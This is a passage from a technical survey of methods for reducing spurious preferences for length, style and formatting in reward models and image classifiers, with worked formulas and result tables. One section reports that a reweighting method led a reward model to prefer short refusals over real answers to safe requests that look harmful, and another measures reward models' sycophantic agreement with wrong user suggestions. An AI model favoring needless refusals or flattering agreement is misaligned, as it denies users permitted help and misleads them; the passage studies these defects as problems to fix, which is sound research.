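Developers can sometimes isolate a spurious cue by hiding part of the input. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. The researchers trained models on three preference datasets and found that removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.2 points. On POVID, whose rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, a text-only model picked the preferred answer 99.5 percent of the time. Text-only accuracy stayed high after the researchers balanced the answer lengths in the test pairs, so length was not the main reason.

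These shortcuts did not transfer. The standard models scored 91.4 percent on new pairs from their own dataset and 68.1 percent on pairs from the other two. On pairs from other datasets, the multimodal models were on average 39.5 points less accurate when a text-only model got the pair wrong than when it got the pair right.

Li and colleagues train two copies of the network side by side. The main branch sees the image, question and answers, while the auxiliary branch sees only the text. Each pair's weight in the main branch's loss is

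$$\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{full}}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the two branches' current losses on that pair. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the main branch cannot lower its loss by manipulating it. With both losses near 0.69 at the start, every pair has a weight of about one half. Once the auxiliary branch has learned the shortcut, a pair with a text loss of 0.1 and a full loss of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.2. If the text loss is 1.2 instead, the weight is 0.75. The main branch therefore learns mostly from pairs that the shortcut gets wrong, and the developer discards the auxiliary branch after training.

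Accuracy on the other datasets rose to 78.5 percent, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell by 1.2 points. Smaller networks also improved, by 6 to 7 points. The developer must know which part of the input contains the shortcuts and which part contains the evidence the model should use, but doesn't need to list the shortcuts. This is easy when the input combines images and text. For a text-only reward model, the closest equivalent might be an auxiliary branch that receives the responses without the prompt. It would capture the same artifacts as RRM and miss the same ones.

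### Early detection in image classifiers

If a network learns a cue first, its outputs early in training should reveal which examples have the cue. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use this in an algorithm called SPARE:

1. Train a classifier normally for the first one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are sets their number.
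3. Give each example a weight based on one over the size of its cluster.
4. For the rest of training, sample examples in proportion to these weights, so that small clusters appear more often.

Two results about a two-layer network support the method. At first, the spurious feature's contribution to the output grows with its strength multiplied by the excess of aligned over conflict examples, much as in the head-start condition of Fazla and Hashemi. Aligned and conflict examples of the same class therefore drift apart. The second result concerns the end of this early phase and depends on noise. A feature's noise-to-signal ratio $R$ is the standard deviation of its noise divided by its magnitude. On majority examples, the core feature then contributes at most about

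$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c}$$

to the output, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios of the spurious and core features. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, ratios of 0.1 and 1 would limit the core feature to 0.14. If the features were equally noisy, the limit would be 1.41, which restricts nothing.

The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images. The last column is for group DRO, which uses the true group of every training image.

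| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method that infers groups | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.0% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 47.7% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

The largest gain over the other group-inferring methods came on UrbanCars, which has two spurious features. Two of the other methods reduced reliance on one feature but increased reliance on the second.

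SPARE doesn't need group labels for its training images, but on these benchmarks the researchers used a labelled validation set to choose when to cluster. On a set of ImageNet photographs without such labels, they inspected the clusters from a few early epochs and had to recognize the cue themselves, in a cluster that contained insects on green leaves.

*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) changes the features a network learns instead of the examples it trains on. The method attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and trains it to predict the label from the features already in that layer. The auxiliary network's gradient does not reach the main network, so this training cannot strengthen those features. At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the layers below it until its predictions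 are close to uniform across the classes. The lower layers lose the features that made the label easy to predict, so the layers above have to use other features.

The sieve works even when the training data contain no conflict examples for resampling to draw on. On BAR, a set of photographs of human activities whose test images have unfamiliar backgrounds, the sieve raised accuracy from 35.3 to 65.8 percent. Accuracy reached 72.1 percent when Tiwari and Shenoy used some of the unfamiliar backgrounds to choose the settings.

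Suppressing an easy feature does not guarantee that the network will learn the hard one. The researchers used images that paired digits with vehicles, as Shah and colleagues had, and tuned the sieve to favor the vehicles. Accuracy fell to chance when they randomized the vehicles, so the network had stopped using the digits. But it scored only 62.4 percent when they randomized the digits, compared with 58.1 percent for ordinary training. On colored digits, where shape was the harder feature, the network trained with the sieve scored 99.5 percent once color was uninformative.

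Neither paper tested its method on a reward model. SPARE would probably have trouble with length, because its noise theorem requires conflict examples to become a vanishing share of the data, but they make up 37 to 44 percent of preference pairs. Many reward models also finish training within one epoch, so a developer would have to cluster the pairs partway through that epoch.

The sieve would be easier to adapt. The auxiliary network could predict the preferred response, and the lower layers could learn to bring its margin to zero. But the sieve would suppress any feature that is easy to use, including relevance to the prompt. To choose settings that favor removing length or style rather than relevance, the developer would need validation pairs in which length or style doesn't predict the preferred response.

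### The cost of removing length

All of these methods can remove something people want. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured this effect for length with reward models built on Vicuna 7B and trained on WebGPT. They divided the data into length-sensitive pairs, in which annotators favored the longer response, and length-neutral pairs, which were the rest. They compared ordinary training against balancing, ODIN and their own method, ALBM.

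| Training method | Overall accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the failures on length-sensitive pairs. Some increase was inevitable, because a model that stops favoring length will misrank the pairs it had ranked correctly only because of length. The increase alone does not show that the debiased models were worse judges.

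Yet balancing and ODIN also failed more often on length-sensitive pairs than on length-neutral ones, which suggests that they had begun to penalize length. ODIN's penalty can cause this because it pushes the correlation between reward and length toward zero, which is the wrong target whenever length and quality really are related. Suppose correctness and length each have a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5, because better answers tend to say more. A perfect judge's scores would also correlate with length at 0.5. To bring its own correlation with length to zero, the quality head could subtract half a unit of reward for every unit of length, but it would then prefer the shorter of two equally correct answers.

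Whether the policies improve depends on how they are judged. In Bu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy to the balanced one in 45 percent of comparisons, preferred the balanced one in 25 percent, and rated the rest as ties. ODIN's policy roughly matched the ordinary one, winning 28 percent and losing 31 percent. In the RRM experiments, ODIN's policy had a lower raw win rate against GPT-4 than the ordinary policy (37.1 versus 41.1 percent), but a much higher one after adjustment for length (48.3 versus 33.5 percent). The choice between ODIN and the ordinary policy may therefore depend on whether one regards the extra length as padding or values the detail.

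ALBM tries to keep length where it belongs. It has a quality head and a length head, like ODIN, and adds a third head that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r = q + p\,\ell$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length score and $p$ is the weight for that prompt. ALBM keeps all three when it scores responses after training. Its policy won 37 percent of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28 percent. Its reward model was only one point more accurate than the ordinary one, and it still failed on 30.5 percent of length-sensitive pairs.

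The third head learns $p$ from the same labels as the rest of the model. If annotators prefer longer answers to legal questions, $p$ should be high for those questions, whether the preference arises because the questions need detail or merely because length impresses the annotators. ALBM can therefore identify prompts on which annotators favor length, but not whether they are right to favor it.

A good result on length also doesn't rule out new problems elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on mitigating such biases, including that of Bu and colleagues, and none had measured whether the resulting policies became more confident in their wording. In their own experiment, a penalty on length did make policies more confident in their wording.

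## Using a first training run to correct the data for a second

After training a biased reward model, a developer can measure which pairs it ranks wrongly and how much its scores move when style changes. Several methods use this information to revise the training data, then train a new model on the revised data.

### Upweighting the first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple version for image and text classifiers:

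1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, $T$, and collect every training example it misclassifies. These examples form the error set.
2. Train a new model on all the data, counting each example in the error set $\lambda$ times.

The method assumes that early errors are mostly conflict examples. A network that has learned only the background gets a waterbird over water right and a waterbird over land wrong, so its errors pick out the conflict examples without background labels. On Waterbirds, waterbirds over land made up 1.2 percent of the training images but 19.1 percent of the error set, and the error set contained 87.5 percent of all such images. The best settings for this dataset were 60 epochs and a weight of 100.

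The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group. Group DRO uses the true group of every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair color) | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

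Averaged over the four datasets, the method closed 75 percent of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

The first run has to stop at the right time. On Waterbirds, the final model did best when the first run lasted 40 to 60 epochs. A network that trains too long can memorize the conflict examples, which then drop out of the error set. Updating the error set during the second run didn't help. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 epochs from the new model's errors, worst-group accuracy was 77.1 percent, compared with 88.6 percent when they recomputed it every 50. A likely reason is that the new model's errors no longer reflect the cue once the model has begun to use the bird.

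The individual examples in the error set hardly mattered. Replacing each one with a random example from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. The mix of groups did matter. Besides conflict examples, the error set contained many waterbirds over water, because waterbirds of any kind were rare in the data. Removing the waterbirds over water lowered accuracy to 80.7 percent.

The method needs no group labels for training, but it does need some for choosing $T$ and $\lambda$, so the developer still has to know what the cue is. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5 percent, lower than with ordinary training. Choosing them with a validation set of 119 labelled images gave 86.9 percent, and half as many images gave 76.0 percent.

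### When early errors are not conflict examples

The assumption is reasonable for a cue that meets Fazla and Hashemi's head-start condition, but less so when a network learns the two features together. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the examples these methods select and the true conflict examples, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. For features that a network builds up in steps, and for a difficult set of paired images, the best score stayed below 0.5. With a score that low, a selection that included every conflict example would still consist mostly of aligned ones. Upweighting the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy.

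Wrong labels cause a different problem, which *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) demonstrates on classifiers. A model that resists label noise will correctly disagree with wrong labels, so those examples enter the error set. Most of them come from the majority group because most examples do. As the noise increased, the error set still contained the true minority examples, but mislabelled majority examples came to outnumber them.

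For example, suppose a cue matches the true class in 950 of 1,000 examples, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A model that uses only the cue will disagree with the labels of 45 correctly labelled examples where the cue is wrong and 95 mislabelled examples where the cue is right. If the second run gives these 140 examples extra weight, about two-thirds of that weight would go to wrong labels.

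The method would be hard to tune on preference data. If the longer answer wins 63 percent of pairs, a reward model that used only length would put the other 37 percent in the error set. Giving those pairs a weight of 1.7 would balance them against the rest. A weight of 5 would favor the shorter answer by a margin of about 1.1, and the weight of 100 that worked on Waterbirds would be far too high. A real reward model also learns something about quality, so a larger share of its errors would be mislabelled pairs. Singhal and colleagues tried confidence-based truncation, which retrains on the pairs a first reward model was least sure of, but it barely reduced the correlation with length on WebGPT.

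An alternative is to estimate how training on each example affects performance on a small, trusted dataset. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses these estimates to reweight training examples for classifiers. Correctly labelled minority examples mostly received high weights, while nearly all the mislabelled ones received weights close to zero. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly even when 40 percent of the labels in the data being reweighted were wrong. The trusted dataset itself needs good labels, including group labels.

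### How patterning assigns a weight to each pair

Patterning applies a similar idea to reward models, with RM-Bench as the trusted dataset. Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma 2 9B for one epoch on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They then estimated how giving any one pair more weight in training would change the loss on each RM-Bench split. Retraining once per pair would have taken far too much compute, so they based the estimates on small random variations of the trained model.

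They produced the variations with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, continuing from the trained weights with gradient steps that included random noise and a pull back toward those weights. This gave 400 nearby versions of the model, which all fit the training data fairly well but in slightly different ways.

For each version, let $\ell_j$ be the loss on training pair $j$, $L$ the average training loss, and $\phi$ the loss on one RM-Bench split. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to pair $j$ is

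$$\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_j - L)$$

where the covariance is taken across the versions. Suppose the versions that fit pair $j$ unusually well also tend to have a low Hard loss. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, which means that more weight on the pair should lower the Hard loss. The covariance gives the size of this effect because extra weight on a pair makes the versions that fit it more probable, and so moves the average of $\phi$ toward their values.

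The susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ with one row for each split and one column for each training pair. The developer chooses a target $d\mu$, which lists the desired change in each split's loss, and calculates the weight of pair $j$ as

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest change in weight that would produce the target in a linear approximation.

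For example, three training pairs might have susceptibilities of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 for a single observable, the Hard loss, with a target of −0.03 and $\alpha$ = 2. Because the susceptibility matrix has only one row, its pseudo-inverse is that row divided by the sum of its squares, 0.06. Multiplying by −0.03 gives −0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Doubling these numbers and adding one gives weights of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1. The first pair, which raises the Hard loss, now has less weight and the other two have more, while the total weight is still 3.

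A larger $\alpha$ can make weights negative. At $\alpha = 12$, the first pair would have a weight of −0.2. For pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight's absolute value. They call this a heuristic because it changes the gradient's strength as well as its direction. For a pair with a margin of 2, swapping produces a gradient $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large as the negative weight would. Reversing the label of a pair that the model already ranks confidently can therefore have a large effect.

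The last step is to train a new reward model from the original base model, using the same pairs with their new weights.

### What patterning did to Gemma 2 9B

After trying several targets, the researchers chose $(2, -1, -2)$ for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, with $\alpha = 250$. This target is meant to make the model worse on Easy, where style helps. Averaged over five runs, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent. The gain on Hard is about as large as the best reported for SteerRM, which needs no retraining. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with separate prompts and responses, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

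A correction should reduce accuracy on Easy somewhat. The rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench, which assumes normally distributed margins, separates the effects of correctness and style. Before patterning, correctness was worth 0.54 standard deviations and a richer style between 0.61 and 0.73. Afterwards, correctness was worth 0.50 and style between 0.13 and 0.33. By this measure, the model relied much less on style and judged correctness almost as well as before.

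The averages hide large differences between domains. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard.

| Domain | Before | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 73.2 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 74.3 / 65.9 | 88.5 / 77.7 / 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 / 52.2 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 52.9 / 29.4 | 70.9 / 52.0 / 31.2 |
| Math | 88.7 / 60.6 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 58.4 / 35.2 | 71.5 / 58.8 / 44.1 |
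| Harmful requests | 99.1 / 98.6 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.4 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.0 / 97.7 |
| Safe requests that look harmful | 96.3 / 92.2 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 75.4 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 93.2 / 84.7 |
| RM-Bench overall | 87.6 / 70.6 / 42.4 | 73.6 / 69.1 / 56.6 | 82.0 / 71.2 / 52.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, the style bias nearly disappeared in chat but did not change in code. On safe requests it reversed, so the model did much better when the right answer was the plainer one.

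Patterning caused smaller losses in accuracy at a milder setting. With a target of $(4, -1, -2)$ and $\alpha = 100$, Hard accuracy rose by 9.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 6.8 points, and RewardBench 2 accuracy hardly changed.

The theory behind the weights assumes small changes, and these were not small. At the main setting, the linear approximation predicts changes in the losses about as large as the losses themselves, and 5.3 percent of the pairs had their labels swapped. The approximation indicated how to change the data, but retraining was needed to show that such a large change would work.

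### Why accuracy collapsed on safe requests

Some questions look alarming but deserve an answer, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In the Easy split, the right response to such a question is long and helpful, and the wrong one is a short refusal. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent.

Patterning attaches a weight to every training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They searched Skywork for pairs with the same structure, in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was a real answer at least twice as long. The 2,112 pairs they found had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, so on those pairs the new model was trained to prefer the refusal.

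Length explained only about 60 percent of the shortfall. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56.

To test the explanation, the researchers reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained. Easy accuracy on safe requests recovered to 83.0 percent, so less than 3 percent of the data had caused about 70 percent of the collapse. Overall Hard accuracy rose slightly to 57.0 percent, and the RewardBench 2 score stayed the same. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the researchers changed only the suspected weights. It also shows that a developer can inspect and edit the correction, which is harder with a penalty or an adversarial head.

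The researchers also tried a finer target, with separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for each of the five domains. It protected safe requests without manual repair, and overall Hard accuracy still rose by 10.2 points. But it swapped the labels of 18.1 percent of pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. Resetting the weights by hand looks like the better choice except on safe requests.

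### Is patterning more than a penalty on length?

Pairs whose chosen response was longer tended to get lower weights under the three-part target, with a correlation of −0.23. Formatting correlated more weakly with the weights, and almost not at all among pairs of similar length.

Wang and colleagues compared patterning with weights based on length alone. The length-based weights raised Hard accuracy to 72.0 percent but lowered Easy accuracy to 46.3 percent, so the model now favored plainer answers. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. The comparison shows that this length rule was far too crude, but not that every length rule would be, because this one was very harsh. It gave a weight of about −1.5 to a pair whose chosen response was one standard deviation longer than usual, relative to the rejected one. The researchers acknowledge that a milder version might do better.

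### Transfer, cost and the choice of benchmark

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each new target then required a full training run. This much computation would be easier to justify if one set of weights worked for many models. Wang and colleagues therefore reused the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models.

| Model trained with the three-part weights | Hard, before | Hard, after | Change on RewardBench 2 |
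|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% | 57.6% | −3.2 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% | 57.9% | −2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 49.4% | −0.6 points |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the original. They did little for Llama, although its reward model started with a similar bias. This suggests that the pairs responsible for a bias depend partly on the base model, not only on the preference data. The learning rates also differed between the two families, but they differed among the Gemma models too, and the weights still worked there.

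It is unclear how much of the improvement would hold outside RM-Bench, because the researchers used the same 1,327 prompts to define the target and measure the result. A target of three numbers leaves little room to fit individual prompts, but the weights could still be tuned to the way GPT-4o rewrites answers for that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is more independent, though the researchers consulted it when choosing the targets and the strength. Accuracy on it fell further with the fifteen-part target, as one would expect if a more detailed target fits RM-Bench more closely at the expense of other data. Nobody applied these reward models to a policy, so it is unknown whether patterning would make a language model's answers less padded.

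Better data can improve a reward model much more than reweighting existing pairs can. Wang and colleagues cite a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B that reached 86.5 percent on Hard after training on a curated set of 26 million pairs. Patterning is for developers who want to keep the pairs they have, and its results show that the Skywork pairs can be used to train a considerably less biased model.

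### Choosing ties that still have something to teach

A first training run can also show which new pairs to add. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to ties, which are pairs of equally good responses whose random labels counteract spurious features. Some ties counteract these features far more than others, and a model trained without ties can help identify the more effective ones.

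If a tie appears with both labels, its average push on the spurious weights has strength

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{|m|}{2}\right)$$

per unit of difference between the responses, where $m$ is the margin. The push is zero when the model is indifferent, so such a tie teaches nothing, and it grows with the size of the margin. With a single random label, a tie at zero margin still moves the weights, but in a random direction, which only adds noise.

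A tie's effect depends on both the strength and the direction of its push, since a tie on length can strengthen a preference for lists. For a log-linear policy, Moya and colleagues derived a formula for the combined effect on spurious reliance, called the tie's influence. They checked the formula by adding single ties and retraining, and 99.8 percent of the time it correctly predicted whether reliance would rise or fall.

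Computing influence requires the curvature of the loss and a way to measure spurious reliance. The margin requires only running the trained model and the reference model on both responses. Under the assumption that the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

$$m\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

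A tie with a margin of 3 should therefore help about six times as much as one with a margin of 1. The benefit always rises with the absolute margin, so a developer can keep the ties with the largest ones.

### How many ties the ranking saves

Moya and colleagues tested the ranking on a log-linear model, a small neural network and Llama 3.2 1B. One Llama task was a version of the earlier hotel choice, with seven irrelevant details that usually followed quality. The other was to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis, usually more of them in the safe response. To make a tie, they changed only the irrelevant hotel details or deleted only the diamonds.

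The test reversed the spurious correlation. The table shows how many ties each method needed for similar accuracy.

| Experiment | Ties chosen by margin | Ties chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model | 100 | About 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama, emojis | 500 | 750 |

Adding 500 ties chosen by the ranking raised accuracy on hotels from 30.5 percent to 92.1 percent, while random ties raised it to 74.6 percent. On emojis, accuracy was 68.4 percent with ranked ties and 59.3 percent with random ties. Accuracy also rose when the spurious details carried no information, so the selected ties had not simply taught the model the opposite shortcut. The ranking, which takes little compute, worked about as well as estimated influence on hotels and better on emojis. The ranking also did better in a single run with Qwen3 4B, a larger model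 from another family.

Ranking the ties saves computation only if the developer has already trained the first model for another reason, such as discovering the bias. In the hotel task, using 300 ties instead of 750 removes 450 examples from a training set of 5,750, but a first run done only to score the ties uses 5,000.

Ranking pairs by margin could save more effort if people had to check that each pair really was tied, because they could check only the top-ranked ones. In these experiments, the two responses were equally good by construction, so a large margin had to come from a spurious feature. The check would be essential for natural data, where a large margin might mean that one response is better and the model has detected this. Without it, ranking by margin would favor pairs that are not ties, and training on them as ties would weaken the model's judgment of quality.

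### Starting again or continuing from the biased model

Just Train Twice, patterning and Selective Tie Learning all let a developer repair the data after a biased run. Each uses the first model to measure the bias, then discards its weights and trains a new model on the repaired data. This leaves open whether the repaired data could correct the biased model directly.

Of the three papers, only *Selective Tie Learning* compares training from the original starting point with training from the biased model. In both cases, Moya and colleagues trained on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties for the same number of steps. The starting point made no difference for the log-linear model, because its loss has a single minimum. For the small neural network, it changed average accuracy on the reversed test by less than half a point.

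For Llama it mattered a great deal. The table gives accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed.

| Task and starting point | 100 ties | 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, fresh start | 55.9% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, biased model | 67.3% | 80.2% |
| Emojis, fresh start | 50.3% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, biased model | 61.3% | 66.8% |

Continuing to train the biased model worked better with few ties and worse with many. The advantage with few ties may come from the ordinary pairs, which the model had already been trained on once.

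Accuracy also overstated how far continued training had corrected the bias. The continued model ranked hotels more accurately, but its response to the irrelevant details had not shrunk. The researchers measured this response as the average squared margin on held-out hotel ties, which would be zero for a model that ignored those details. It was 27.4 for the biased model, 32.8 after continued training with all 2,000 ties, and 0.48 after a fresh start. The corresponding typical margins were about 5.2, 5.7 and 0.7.

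One possible explanation is that the second pass over the ordinary pairs enlarged every margin, including the part due to real quality, which could then outweigh the spurious part more often. In that case, ranking accuracy would improve, but a policy could still exploit the remaining bias.

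## Correcting a finished reward model without retraining it

A developer who cannot afford to retrain a reward model, or who downloaded one without its training data, can still change how the model turns its activations into a score. These corrections take little compute, but they can use only information the activations already carry, so they cannot add information about correctness if it is missing.

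### Refitting the last layer

The simplest correction comes from image classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier normally, then refitted only its last layer on a small set of images in which the spurious correlation did not hold. The refitted classifier matched or beat the best methods of the time on benchmarks such as Waterbirds. For large ImageNet models, refitting took minutes on a single GPU.

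Last-layer retraining assumes that ordinary training has already produced good features and has only weighted them badly, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains. Qiu and colleagues supported this assumption by recovering core features from networks that barely used them. But networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, according to *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024). Hameed and colleagues refitted the classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group.

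Refitting a reward model's head would be a logistic regression on the difference between the activations of the chosen and rejected answers, using pairs in which length or style does not predict the winner. The head of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 weights, so it could overfit a small set of pairs. All three papers studied classifiers, so they do not establish how well the method works on reward models.

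### Removing a direction

Projection changes the score without any new preference labels. Suppose an answer's final activations are $h = (3, 4)$, the head's weights are $w = (0.5, 0.25)$, and length corresponds to the direction $p = (1, 0)$. The reward is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2.5$. Projection subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p = (0, 4)$$

The reward is now 1.0. Because the head is linear, setting its weights to $(0, 0.25)$ would have the same effect. Projection at this layer is therefore equivalent to deleting one component of the head's weights, whereas refitting can adjust all of them.

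Projecting out a spurious feature's direction causes problems when the activations also represent quality along that direction. Suppose a longer answer shifts the activations by $(2, 0)$, which adds 1 to the reward. The table shows four ways the activations might represent correctness, each of which adds 0.75 to the reward before projection.

| Shift due to correctness | Reward for correctness before | Reward for correctness after |
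|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0.75 | −0.25 |

In all four cases, the original model scores a long wrong answer above a short right one. Projection fixes this in the top row without reducing the reward for correctness, but in the next row it also removes two-thirds of that reward. With a shift of $(1.5, 0)$, the projected model scores right and wrong answers the same, and no linear head could reward correctness without also rewarding length. With a shift of $(2, -1)$, the projected model scores wrong answers above right ones, though a refitted head could avoid this by giving the second activation a negative weight.

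### What projection did to five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested projection on four recent reward models with high scores on RewardBench 2 and on an older one built on DeBERTa. To find the length direction, they had a language model lengthen correct solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, from an average of 171 words to 477. They measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length.

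| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before and after | Verbose correct solution, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

The four recent models penalized length on these problems. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. Projection recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four models and hardly changed their accuracy on concise solutions. DeBERTa, by contrast, favored length. Projection removed that bias but did not give the model the ability to judge mathematics, and its accuracy fell to about chance.

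Projection also reduced a bias against hedging. Before projection, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answer. After projection, the penalty was within four points of zero in every model. Some of the original preference was reasonable, however, since a model that can identify the right answer should score it higher without the hedge. On GSM8K questions that the Skywork Llama model could answer, it preferred the plain version every time before projection and 59.9 percent of the time afterward.

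Useful information shared a direction with a bias more clearly in the case of confidence labels. Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and measured the correlation between the rating a reward model preferred and the model's accuracy. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama. Removing only half of each component kept the correlation at 0.35 in the Llama model. A developer would therefore need to tune the strength of the correction for each reward model.

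Results for position bias were mixed. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, projection cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. Skywork Llama's standard deviation stayed at about 7.6 points.

Sycophancy was too entangled with helpful agreement for projection to remove. Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer, then measured how often the reward model agreed with a wrong suggestion on questions it could otherwise answer (harmful agreement) and with a right suggestion on questions it could not (helpful agreement). On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, projection cut Skywork Qwen 8B's harmful agreement from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but also cut its helpful agreement from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's harmful agreement rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent, while its helpful agreement fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

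The reward models' scores also correlated weakly with how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues argue that a single direction cannot correct this, because the effect depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content.

Removing the length, position, hedging and confidence directions together had little effect on general ranking ability, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. But a direction estimated on math problems may not suit other text. The AllenAI model's scores on RewardBench 2 already rose with length, at a correlation of 0.37, and removing the length direction estimated on GSM8K increased the correlation to 0.44. The researchers interpret this as undoing a penalty on length, but the correction could equally have added a bias on prompts where the model had no such penalty.

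### Suppressing formatting features with a sparse autoencoder

If one direction mixes several properties, a sparse autoencoder might separate them. This is a network that learns to represent an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, nearly always zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths. Training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. Many of the resulting features have a recognizable meaning.

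Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of the reward models they wanted to correct:

1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 Markdown answers and a plain-text copy of each with the same words.
2. For every feature, the researchers computed the average difference in strength between the two versions and the variance of that difference. They selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown.
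3. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set these ten features to zero, decoded the result and passed it on to the next layer.

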